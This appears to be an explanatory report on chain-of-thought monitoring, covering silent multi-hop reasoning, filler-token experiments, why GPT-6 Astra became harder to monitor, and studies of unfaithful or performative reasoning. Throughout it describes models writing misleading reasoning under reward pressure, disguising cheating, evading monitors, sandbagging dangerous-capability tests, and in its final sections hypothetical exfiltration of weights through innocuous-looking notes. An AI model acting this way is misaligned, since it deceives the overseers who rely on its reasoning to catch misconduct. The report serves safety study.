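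One test gave evidence against hidden reasoning. Without filler or solved examples, Qwen3-235B got 57.3% of the multiplications right. Adding filler, in this case counting to 100, raised this to 60.9%. When the researchers blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, the model couldn't work on the problem at those positions, but it still scored 60.7%. Nearly all of the gain remained, so it can't have come from calculations about the particular question. The filler might have changed where the model directed its attention, or moved the answer further from the question. The gain was also small compared with other variation in the experiments, since the same model scored about 42% without filler in a second set of runs.

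This undermines the simplest reading of filler results, but probably not for every model. Qwen models gain less from filler than most. Greenblatt found no significant benefit for Qwen3-235B, and Brauer and colleagues found a small one for a larger Qwen model, but only on the letter questions. There is good evidence that DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, the other model Brauer and colleagues studied closely, work on the question while processing the dots. Outsiders can't run these tests on Claude, Gemini or GPT models, some of which gain the most from filler.

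### A second instruction, and attempts at training

It matters for oversight whether a model can use filler for something other than its assigned task. Baherwani and colleagues told Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to reply "N/A" if the product was odd. The model did so for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and filler made it no worse at the other multiplications. Nobody reading the filler could have told that the model was checking for odd products.

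The check is very easy, however, because a product is odd only if both numbers are odd, so the model has to look at just two digits. Its low scores suggest that it struggled to apply a second instruction while answering immediately, not that the arithmetic was too hard. When the rule depended on the remainder after dividing the product by 3, filler made no significant difference, and Opus 4.5 followed the rule about 10% of the time. Qwen3-235B went from 0% to 98.8% on odd products, but its accuracy on the other multiplications fell from 69.4% to 52.1%. Baherwani and colleagues present these results as evidence of a capability and don't claim that filler would help a model get past a monitor in practice.

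They also tried to strengthen the ability by training Qwen3-235B, and mostly failed. In one experiment, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and let the model choose its own filler. On multiplication, it soon settled on colours, fruits and the words of the NATO alphabet. It became much better at multiplying, but not because of the filler. On 10,000 problems after training, it scored 73.6% with filler and 73.2% without. Training it to imitate filler written by Opus 4.5 didn't work either. That makes sense, because the numbers from 1 to 100 look the same whatever a model computes while writing them, so imitating them doesn't teach the computation.

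Another experiment tested whether the model would learn to hide useful work inside ordinary reasoning. The model had to reason about two math problems in turn, and a monitor penalised it for mentioning the second while it was supposed to be working on the first. It learned to write empty remarks about the first problem and still got 96.5% of the second problems right. Baherwani and colleagues then replaced the remarks with a single random token, and the score didn't drop, so the remarks contained no hidden work.

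Rewarding the model for misleading a reader had more effect. In that experiment, the reward was higher if the original version of the model could not get the answer from the reasoning. The model learned to state the correct answer early, write "wait" or "however", argue for a wrong answer, and then give the correct one as its final answer. So under pressure on its text, this model learned to write misleading reasoning more readily than it learned to reason silently. That is mildly reassuring about filler, but the evidence comes from a single model that already gained little from filler. The models that gain the most seem to have learned to use it during ordinary training.

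### Following a chain of remembered facts

Combining remembered facts is harder to test than arithmetic, because a model can often guess the answer from loose associations. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could answer correctly without working out that the year was 1984, if her name often appeared near "United States" in its training data. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data, to prevent such guesses.

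Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. So how a model learned a fact seems to affect whether it can use it without writing, and tests with invented facts may underestimate what models can do with knowledge from pretraining.

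Greenblatt's later tests, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, combine real facts in ways that probably nobody has written down. In one question, the model must add the atomic number of lanthanum to 1900 and give the day of the month on which that year's winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature was born. It has to get from lanthanum to 57, from 1957 to Albert Camus, and from Camus to 7 November. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly. Greenblatt chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. He also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as little more than another name for Andrew Johnson.

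With filler, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right, compared with 46% and 18% without it. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7% with filler, and GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did clearly better than chance on four hops. Newer models were not always better, since Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, but it costs a third as much to use, so it may be smaller. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the harder of Leo Gao's two questions but only 36% on a set of similar questions, so the 80% overstates how well it does on questions of that kind.

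The drop at four hops is steeper than accumulated errors alone would produce. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 60% on two-hop questions to 34% on three-hop questions, so it kept about 57% of its successes. If the fourth hop had been no harder than the third, it would have answered about 19% of the four-hop questions correctly. This is only suggestive, because the questions at each length differ in other ways, but we would expect such a drop if the model were running out of layers. GPT-6 Astra has since passed that point, reaching four or five hops by Subramani's estimate.

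Recalling facts seems to be what uses up the layers. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables of every fact it might need, so that it only had to look up each step in the prompt. With the problem and tables repeated, it answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and over 75% of the four-hop ones. An AI agent usually has files, messages and instructions in its prompt, so trivia tests may understate how many steps it can take without writing them down. Greenblatt also expects that the facts a misaligned model would need to sabotage its developers or escape are much more closely associated with each other than lanthanum and Camus are.

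Scoring only exact answers can understate silent reasoning too. When Greenblatt asked Gemini 3 Pro to add up six numbers it had to recall, 75% of its answers were within 10 of the correct total, which was typically about 288. A rough answer might be good enough for judging whether an action is worth the risk, even though it is useless in a competition.

Smaller models can do very little of this. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of different sizes and asked each for a person's year of birth, which the model could find only by way of another person. Most did little better than guessing. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got about half right, but 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage. These results fit the view that larger pretraining runs improve silent reasoning, though they can't separate the effect of model size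 from that of lower perplexity.

The ability also affects models that do write out their reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model taking two hops per written step could in principle reason twice as deeply in a chain of thought of the same length. On the lanthanum question, such a model might write "Camus" and then "7". A reader would see the winner's name but not the atomic number or the year that led to it.

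## Why GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and acknowledged the same day that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence is in the accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both of the main explanations for declining monitorability may apply to Astra. It is more capable than Sol, and according to press reports it also uses recurrent depth, which means it runs some of its layers more than once before producing a token. But OpenAI changed the pretraining, the reinforcement learning and apparently the architecture between the two models, so we can't tell from the overall drop which change was responsible.

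### What the monitors could see

OpenAI had each model carry out tasks, then asked a monitor a question about what the model had done. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol in every case, but OpenAI varied what it could read:

- The reasoning-only monitor saw the task and the chain of thought.
- The action-only monitor saw the task, the model's outputs, the commands it gave to software tools and the results that came back.
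- The full-context monitor saw all of this. OpenAI uses this kind to watch over Astra in practice.

A monitor that sees only a model's actions can catch it deleting a customer database, because the command alone is enough evidence. But if a model does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, its actions may look the same whether it lacked the ability or failed on purpose. OpenAI hopes the chain of thought will show the difference in such cases.

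Most of the tasks came from Guan and colleagues' test suite. In some, OpenAI changed the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor had to detect whether the change had affected the answer. In others, the monitor had to identify which steps the model had taken or whether it had cheated.

In the main comparison, OpenAI did nothing to encourage the models to avoid detection. The reasoning-only monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, although the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. The full-context monitor also did worse at most lengths, but the action-only monitor did better with Astra.

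Only part of the improvement in action-only monitoring is encouraging. On some questions, Astra's answers admitted more often than Sol's to relying on information that OpenAI had added, which is a real gain. But in one test both models leaked the same confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often only because Astra hid them less skilfully. Some of the remaining difference arose because the monitor wrongly suspected Sol. Full-context scores also fell while action-only scores rose, so Astra's written reasoning was evidently adding less to what the monitor could learn from Astra's actions.

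### Shorter reasoning

Most of the drop in reasoning-only monitoring performance came from Astra writing less. At the same effort setting, its reasoning was much shorter than Sol's, was more often empty or nearly empty, and more often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. On several tasks, the gap between the two models largely closed when OpenAI compared long traces of similar length.

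Suppose a monitor scores 0.5 on traces of 500 tokens and 0.8 on traces of 2,000, whichever model wrote them. If Sol typically writes 2,000 tokens and Astra writes 500, the monitor will do much worse with Astra, even though the two models' traces are equally easy to monitor at the same length. Astra is still harder to monitor in practice, because the monitor has to work with the short traces it writes. OpenAI might recover some of the loss by making Astra reason for longer, at extra cost.

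The length of Astra's reasoning explained only part of the problem, because Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length on tests of destructive actions and on health questions that included a patient's opinion. OpenAI's additions to the prompt changed Astra's answers, but its written reasoning justified them on seemingly independent grounds. Astra's wording also made it harder to monitor on programming tasks that tempted the models to cheat. Sol tended to state outright that it was bypassing a restriction, while Astra often described its workaround as a normal way of dividing up the code. OpenAI thinks this is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, but doesn't consider it proof of deliberate concealment.

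A model might write less because it does more of its reasoning in its activations, or because it uses fewer words for the same steps. Astra seems to do both. AISI, which also tested Astra, found that it reasoned in a more compressed style than Sol. AISI could generally follow the reasoning, but more of the phrases had no clear meaning. OpenAI thinks Astra has both less need and less tendency to put its reasoning into words. The need and the tendency call for different responses, because further training might restore a habit of writing reasoning down but can't easily make a model depend on doing so.

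Weaker monitoring also makes other evidence about Astra harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Some of that difference could come from weaker detection rather than better behaviour. For example, if each model had misbehaved 100 times, and monitors had caught Sol 80 times and Astra 40 times, Astra would still have received half as many flags. The actual loss of detection is probably smaller, because a monitor that can see a model's actions catches a lot of misbehaviour.

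### More control over the text

OpenAI also repeated its earlier test of whether models can follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. Longer traces are harder to control, so it compared traces of similar length. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and with all eight kinds of instruction. In AISI's test, Astra complied 93% of the time and Sol 48%. Each model's rate differs greatly between the two tests, but Astra's was much higher than Sol's in both.

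In one of OpenAI's tasks, the models had to alternate capital and small letters while solving a problem about decaying particles. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning on how or whether to follow the instruction, but didn't follow it. Sol eventually stopped using words and wrote a line of symbols. Astra alternated its letters while doing the calculation. All three answered correctly.

Another task required the models to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk, a ceramic mug and dust in the air, then gave the right answer.

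In the particle problem, Astra controlled text it was using to calculate, whereas in the question about the official it only had to recall a name, so it could fill its reasoning with anything. A controllability score can therefore rise simply because the model needs its reasoning for fewer questions. This may be one reason OpenAI found that controllability and no-CoT capability rose together. OpenAI could measure how well Astra controls reasoning it depends on by counting only the questions Astra can't answer immediately.

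When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, Astra succeeded more often than Sol, particularly against monitors that couldn't see its actions. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning that a task required.

### Half an hour of mathematics

AISI also tested how well Astra could solve competition mathematics problems without any written reasoning. It estimated a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that the estimate for Astra could be too high because some of the problems may have been in its training data.

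Greenblatt's trend doubles every nine months. Starting from 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, it reaches about 7 minutes by September 2026. Astra's 30.9 minutes is more than four times as long, which puts it roughly two doublings, or a year and a half, ahead of the trend.

This comparison is rough, because Greenblatt and AISI used different sets of problems and may have judged solving times differently. If AISI's times are twice as long as Greenblatt's for equally hard problems, Astra's horizon on Greenblatt's scale is only about 15 minutes, or one doubling ahead. Most of Greenblatt's problems were also fairly easy, so his set was not well suited to measuring a horizon of half an hour.

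Comparing Astra with Sol avoids some of these difficulties, because AISI tested both and any error that scales all its solving times by the same factor cancels out of the ratio. The increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is about 3.1 doublings, which would take 28 months at Greenblatt's rate.

Contamination could still distort the ratio if Astra had seen problems that Sol hadn't. Suppose Astra remembered the answers to 30% of the half-hour problems and could work out 30% of the rest. It would get 51% of them right (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3) and appear to have a half-hour horizon, even though it could solve only 30% of such problems without remembering the answers.

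The evidence that Astra improved is stronger than the evidence for how much it improved. OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more than earlier models with its reasoning switched off, even on tasks that required an immediate number and so left no room for working in the answer. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer this setting to users, so outsiders will find the result hard to check.

### OpenAI's explanation

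Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, was working at OpenAI when Astra came out. He said the company believed the drop came from a jump in intelligence, not from changes in architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought. Pachocki took a similar view, saying that monitoring might get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes" (Fortune, 2026).

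Pachocki gave those reasons in *An Alien Mind*, three days after the release. Better pretraining had made models much smarter even when they didn't reason in words. Models were also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, they now mixed their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, and developers had to supervise many of these interactions.

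The explanation about supervised messages is more about training than intelligence. An agent that learns to leave something out of its messages may start leaving it out of its reasoning too, just as it might if training penalized its answers. Developers might reduce this effect by changing how agents learn to communicate, whereas no developer wants to give up better pretraining.

Pachocki also says OpenAI expected the method to cover the abilities that a model gains by reasoning in text, but not bad tendencies that don't rely on written reasoning. As pretraining improves, a model can do more without reasoning in text, so the method covers a smaller share of its abilities.

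In the system card, OpenAI makes a narrower claim about architecture than Korbak did. It is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain why Astra's controllability is different. It doesn't make the same claim about how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, and it reports no comparison of Astra with and without recurrent depth. In November, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Recurrent depth could therefore have contributed to Astra's long time horizon and short traces, even if it had no effect on controllability.

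### How much recurrent depth could explain

Pachocki has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about three and a half years before Astra, and Redwood Research expects ordinary scaling to double a model's depth every three to four years. So even if Astra is twice as deep as GPT-4, it is about as deep as expected without recurrent depth. This is fairly good evidence that recurrent depth was not the main reason Astra became harder to monitor.

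But looping may help a model more than its depth alone would suggest. Pachocki's figure could also understate how much Astra can reason over a long answer, if the figure covers only a single token and Astra's depth grows with the length of the answer. This happens in some looped designs, where a model starting on a new token can use what its final loops stored for earlier tokens.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough for outsiders to tell why GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report changes of this kind.

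Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, welcomed what OpenAI had said about depth, but *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes him comparing the number of loops to a dial that OpenAI might have set low for now and could easily turn up. Fortune found that several other safety experts were also less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. These are good reasons to worry about recurrent depth in future models, but they have little bearing on what happened with Astra.

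### Whether the drop exceeds the trend

Mowshowitz argues that greater general capabilities explain much of Astra's decline in monitorability, but not all of it. Based on those capabilities, he would have expected a time horizon of five to nine minutes without written reasoning. He suspects something else contributed, such as recurrent depth, new training data or accidental pressure on the reasoning.

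His argument assumes that pretraining had been improving at its usual pace, but there is evidence that it hadn't. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that the logarithm of perplexity has been falling about seven times faster for OpenAI's models since early 2026. If no-CoT capability sped up by the same factor, the 28 months of progress between Sol and Astra would take only four months, which would explain the jump without a change in architecture.

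However, nobody has shown that the two move in proportion. Recurrent depth may also have lowered Astra's perplexity, in which case some of the apparent improvement in pretraining came from the architecture. The jump is therefore compatible with OpenAI's explanation, but also with a substantial contribution from recurrent depth.

Controllability is harder to explain by pretraining alone, because it rose during Astra's reinforcement learning. In March, OpenAI had reported that further post-training reduced controllability in earlier models. Either OpenAI changed something relevant in Astra's training, or a more capable model responds differently to the same kind of training.

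Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), in work published by METR, fine-tuned four reasoning models on sets of about 240 examples in which the reasoning followed instructions. The models' average controllability on a different set of tasks rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, with the largest gains on instructions to use a particular letter case, avoid certain words or add given sentences. The experiment shows that training can increase controllability without making a model more intelligent. However, the models still scored far below Astra, so it does not show that this is what happened to Astra.

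Better pretraining is the most likely main reason Astra can do more without writing, and reinforcement learning probably explains much of its greater control over what it writes. Recurrent depth may well have added to what Astra can do without writing, but it's impossible to say how much without measurements from OpenAI.

### A comparison that could separate the causes

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies estimate how much each change in architecture or training raised a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, both overall and without written reasoning. They would then compare the two gains with the historical pattern.

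Suppose models have typically gained 5 points without written reasoning for every 10 they gained overall. A new training method that adds 10 points overall and 5 without written reasoning fits this pattern of general progress. If adding loops instead brings 10 points overall and 12 without written reasoning, the loops have disproportionately increased what the model can do silently. Redwood would first fine-tune the models on similar tasks, so that a model that isn't used to answering immediately doesn't get a misleadingly low score. Ideally, it would measure the silent abilities that matter most for subverting oversight, since a general index could rise because a model recalls trivia better.

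For Astra, OpenAI could train two smaller models on the same data, one with recurrent depth and one without, until they reached the same perplexity. If the model with recurrent depth did much better when both had to answer immediately, recurrent depth would have an effect beyond improving prediction. If they did about equally well, OpenAI's explanation would look much stronger. Both models would have to be large enough to do some multi-step reasoning silently, or we would learn little about Astra from the test.

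Explaining why controllability rose requires a separate experiment. OpenAI could repeat part of Astra's reinforcement learning without supervising the messages the model sends to people and other agents. If controllability stopped rising, pressure from supervising those messages would be the likely cause of the original rise. If it rose just as fast, OpenAI would have to look for the cause in the tasks themselves or in what the model learned before reinforcement learning.

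The newer GPT-6.2 Astra could provide another comparison if OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra's architecture and number of loops. Any further increase in what the model can do without writing out its reasoning would then have to come from its training.

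## What written reasoning reveals about a model's intentions

GPT-6 Astra can apparently do half an hour's worth of competition mathematics without writing down any reasoning. A model like that could also decide to mislead its user without writing the decision down, and a monitor reading its reasoning would have to infer the decision from what it did write.

Inferring a model's intentions from its written reasoning is harder than checking a calculation. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to choose between three suppliers, and the agent writes that Firm B delivers two days sooner than the others, then picks Firm B. Anyone can confirm the delivery times, but they don't show whether the agent chose Firm B for its speed or because the agent's developer owns it. To conclude that the agent wanted fast delivery, a reader has to assume that any other motive would have appeared in the text.

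### The case that the trace was never the reasoning

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers shouldn't start from that assumption. Models do better on hard problems when they write first, and Wang compares three explanations:

- The model reasons in the words it writes.
- The model reasons in its activations, and the words report only part of this.
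- Writing gives the model more computation, and it matters little what the words are.

Suppose a model writes that a train travelling at 60 km/h for three hours covers 180 km, then uses that distance in its next step. If the model reasons in words, changing 180 to 240 should change its answer to match. If it needs only the extra computation that comes with producing more text, replacing the written steps with filler of the same length should work just as well. If it reasons in its activations, researchers should be able to find the 180 there before the model writes it, and to change the answer by altering the activations but not the text.

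Wang finds some evidence for each explanation but thinks the second has the most. Models often leave things that influenced them out of their written reasoning, their activations can contain an answer before the text does, and researchers have improved models' reasoning by adjusting a few internal features. Wang acknowledges that few of these experiments kept the amount of computation constant, so the conclusion is a default assumption that may not hold for every task. Wang also accepts that the text is worth monitoring when a harmful act requires step-by-step computation.

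An ordinary transformer needs written intermediate results on long problems, so its reasoning depends on both the text and the activations. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won’t Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted pieces of artificial reasoning into models' traces. The insertions changed the models' answers, which suggests that the text is more than a report. But the models didn't acknowledge the influence, so text can affect a model's answer without the model giving an honest account of it.

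### Answers that come before the reasoning

The most direct support for the sceptics comes from Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*. They studied how early in its reasoning one can tell which option a model will choose on a multiple-choice question. They tried to predict the choice in three ways:

- A probe read the model's activations.
- The researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once.
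- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and could reply that the model hadn't yet committed to an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly test recall, the first two methods were accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor was. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy changed as the model wrote. A difference of zero means both changed at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's reasoning may have been partly for show even on the harder set.

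One question was what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's choice with over 90% confidence before the model had written a word. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading did not change.

But early confidence doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is for show. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right for Python 2. At step 38 the model considered the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's reading switched to another answer. The written steps served as a check on the early answer, though such checks usually confirm it. Expressions of doubt also seem to reflect real uncertainty. In responses where the probe was never less than 90% confident, the model reconsidered, backtracked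 or had a sudden realisation in 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in the others.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for the same pattern in nine open-weight models on seven benchmarks. At each step they recorded whether the right answer was already likely in the activations and whether it had appeared in the text. The two matched on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the internal answer had already settled and the model kept writing. Replacing the text of these steps made almost no difference to accuracy, which suggests that much of it was unnecessary. The 61.9% figure is less informative, because the method counts the text as having reached an answer only when the answer itself appears, so a step where the model had ruled out every other option in writing would still count as a mismatch.

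These experiments show when a model settles on an answer, but an overseer mostly wants to know why. An agent that has already chosen Firm B might still write down its real reason, or it might write a comparison of suppliers that looks exactly like a genuine one.

### Influences that models leave out

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used hints to test more directly whether models give their reasons. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, picked out the cases where the hint changed the answer, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints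 for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced a model's answer, the model acknowledged it at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did, so a model's size doesn't make a low rate inevitable.

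The exact percentages depend on what counts as a mention. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 traces, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A simple keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so someone who reads only the answers misses most of them. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgement when they answer, but they may just leave it out because answers are short.

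A model may also leave an influence out of its written reasoning because it seems unremarkable. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. If other models behave the same way, tests with innocuous hints overstate how often models hide something that matters. But a model that treats its own aim as innocuous would presumably leave that aim out too.

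### When the hidden part takes work

Most of these hints were very easy to use. A model needs no written reasoning to follow a note that gives the answer as A. METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and measured how well models could solve each one without writing out their reasoning. One clue was a software log that gave the expected answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

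METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't solve without writing out their reasoning. It found only three, or about one in 7,000, in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, found a similar though weaker pattern in 11 models, including newer ones. They planted hints toward wrong answers, either openly in the data around a question or as a rule that the model had to work out. GPT-5.5 chose the openly planted answers without disclosing the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same options when there was no hint. With the harder hints, the difference was 5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed the harder hints but nearly always disclosed it. The low figures may arise because a model fails to work out a hint or because it decides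 against using the hint after thinking it through.

They also tried kinds of hint that some of the models could solve without writing out their reasoning. The models still rarely followed a hint without mentioning it, and the rate did not exceed 30% for any combination of model and hint. This is good news about current models, but those that can solve the hints without writing mention them out of habit, not because they have to. Such habits can change. When Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, the model learned to mention fewer of its shortcuts.

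### What OpenAI's tests measure

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI went well beyond hints. Their suite has 13 evaluations in 24 settings, and each evaluation belongs to one of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change explains the model's behaviour.
- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions. Experts list these in advance, and the monitor has to tell which steps the model took.
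- Outcome tests use behaviour that researchers can measure independently, such as cheating on a programming task. The monitor has to predict it from what it reads.

Intervention tests come closest to measuring whether a monitor can identify a model's intentions, because the monitor has to explain the model's behaviour, whereas it can do well on process tests by following the mathematics.

The score multiplies the monitor's success rates on positive and negative cases. Suppose a model cheats on 40 of 200 programming tasks. The monitor flags 34 of those 40 and wrongly flags 16 of the 160 honest solutions. It scores 34/40 × 144/160 = 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 160 of the 200 tasks, or 80%, but it would score 0.

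Intervention tests are harder to score because researchers can only estimate how many answers a hint caused. If a model gives the hinted answer in 12 of 30 runs without the hint and 15 of 30 with it, the hint seems to explain three of the 15. The difference may easily be due to chance, in which case a monitor that correctly finds no influence scores 0 on the question.

In the original study's test for sandbagging, monitorability appeared to drop late in a reinforcement learning run. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced the drop to noise, because by then the hints had almost no effect and there was hardly any sandbagging to detect. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether an effect is real and the rest to score the monitor. With this change, the late part of the reinforcement learning run has too few valid questions to give a result.

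Negative cases, where the model would have given the same answer without the hint, are also a problem. The hint may still have influenced the answer, so a monitor that flags it isn't necessarily wrong. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, therefore score only the influences that a model leaves out. They acknowledge that a model could get a perfect score by claiming that everything influenced it.

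### What OpenAI found

In almost every setting, a monitor that read the written reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and answers. The monitor also benefited more from extra thinking time when it could read the reasoning.

Most of the reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs did little to reduce monitorability. The main exception was a test called Scruples, which checks whether a monitor can detect that a model is trying to please its user, and on which monitorability was very low. This fits the worry that a model can make brief decisions without writing them down, since agreeing with someone takes hardly any reasoning.

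A smaller model that reasons at length is easier to monitor than an equally capable larger one that reasons briefly, so OpenAI suggests that developers may sometimes need to choose the smaller model. The developer then gives up a little capability and pays for more computation, and users may have to wait longer. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax."

Replacing a larger model with a smaller one probably shows a monitor more about the model's calculations than about its aims. The smaller model has to write down steps that the larger one can do in its activations. But deciding to favour Firm B is easy enough that even a small model doesn't have to write it down, though it might reveal the preference simply because it writes more.

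Another method is to question the model afterwards. OpenAI asked models whether they had made real use of a hint, and let the monitor read their reasoning about how to reply. This improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning was short, and asking repeatedly helped further. Giving the monitor only the replies helped less, so the models revealed more in their reasoning about the question than in their answers. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and they come from models such as o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which had less control over their reasoning than Astra has. A model can learn from a follow-up question what the monitor suspects, and one with good control over its reasoning could then avoid revealing it.

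### Text for the answer and text about the aim

People often expect a model's reasons to become visible once a task is hard enough to require writing. Bürger and colleagues show why that doesn't follow. They use the example of a model that diagnoses patients and might take a patient's age into account:

| What the model needs to write for | How age could affect the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The model recognises the disease at once, age included |
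| The diagnosis, but not the effect of age | The model converts laboratory values in writing, then allows for age in a single forward pass |
| The diagnosis and the effect of age | Age slightly biases many of the written steps |
| Several steps in a row about age itself | The model has to work out what the patient's age implies |

Bürger and colleagues looked for hidden influences on questions that the model couldn't answer without writing, whereas earlier demonstrations mostly used questions that it could. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's details and laboratory results. The researchers kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without written reasoning. They then compared about a thousand runs per case with and without the sentence stating the patient's sex.

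The patient's sex must have influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field that records a query about the drug thyroxine must have influenced at least 24%. Almost none of the written reasoning included either factor as a basis for the diagnosis.

The model might have reasoned without regard to sex and then adjusted its answer at the end. To test this, the researchers took reasoning the model had written without the sentence, found the point where its answer had settled, and inserted the sentence there. The sentence then had only about 7% of the effect it had when present from the start. For the thyroxine field, the figure was 14%. Most of the influence therefore worked through the written reasoning, although someone reading that reasoning wouldn't have found it.

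A patient's sex can be a valid medical reason, so the model had no motive to hide it. Influences can evidently go unmentioned without any intention to conceal them. The largest model in the study had 31 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Bürger and colleagues expect influences to appear in the text when a model needs many consecutive steps to process them, unless the model has strong control over what it writes or its training pressured it to hide them.

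A monitor has the best chance of detecting a model's intentions when the model is carrying out a long plan. An agent trying to copy its own weights to an outside computer would have to keep notes on the company's machines, and a monitor might well find them suspicious. But the agent can record the facts it needs without writing down why it needs them. An administrator could also have a use for the note "The backup server accepts outside connections", so if the agent's job is to look after backups, its notes may look entirely ordinary.

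A model may decide to deceive without showing any sign of it in its written reasoning. Suppose a developer gives a model a multiple-choice test on how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and the model recognises the topic and deliberately picks a wrong answer. That decision takes about one step, so the model doesn't need to write it down, and its written reasoning can contain a believable mistake instead. The developer would learn more from comparing the model's score with its score on equally hard questions about harmless microbes than from reading the reasoning.

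The agent choosing a supplier is somewhere in between. It may need to write down prices, delivery times and guarantees, and everything it writes may be true. But if it favours Firm B, it can give delivery more weight because Firm B does best there. The preference then affects the choice through the weighting, much as the patient's sex affected the diagnosis.

### Testing a suspected motive

Written reasoning can still suggest what to test. *Model Incrimination* describes a method for finding out whether a model's worrying behaviour comes from bad intent or something else, such as confusion. Investigators read the chain of thought for possible explanations, then change the model's environment to see which is right. The paper tries this in six settings where models acting as agents do something that looks concerning.

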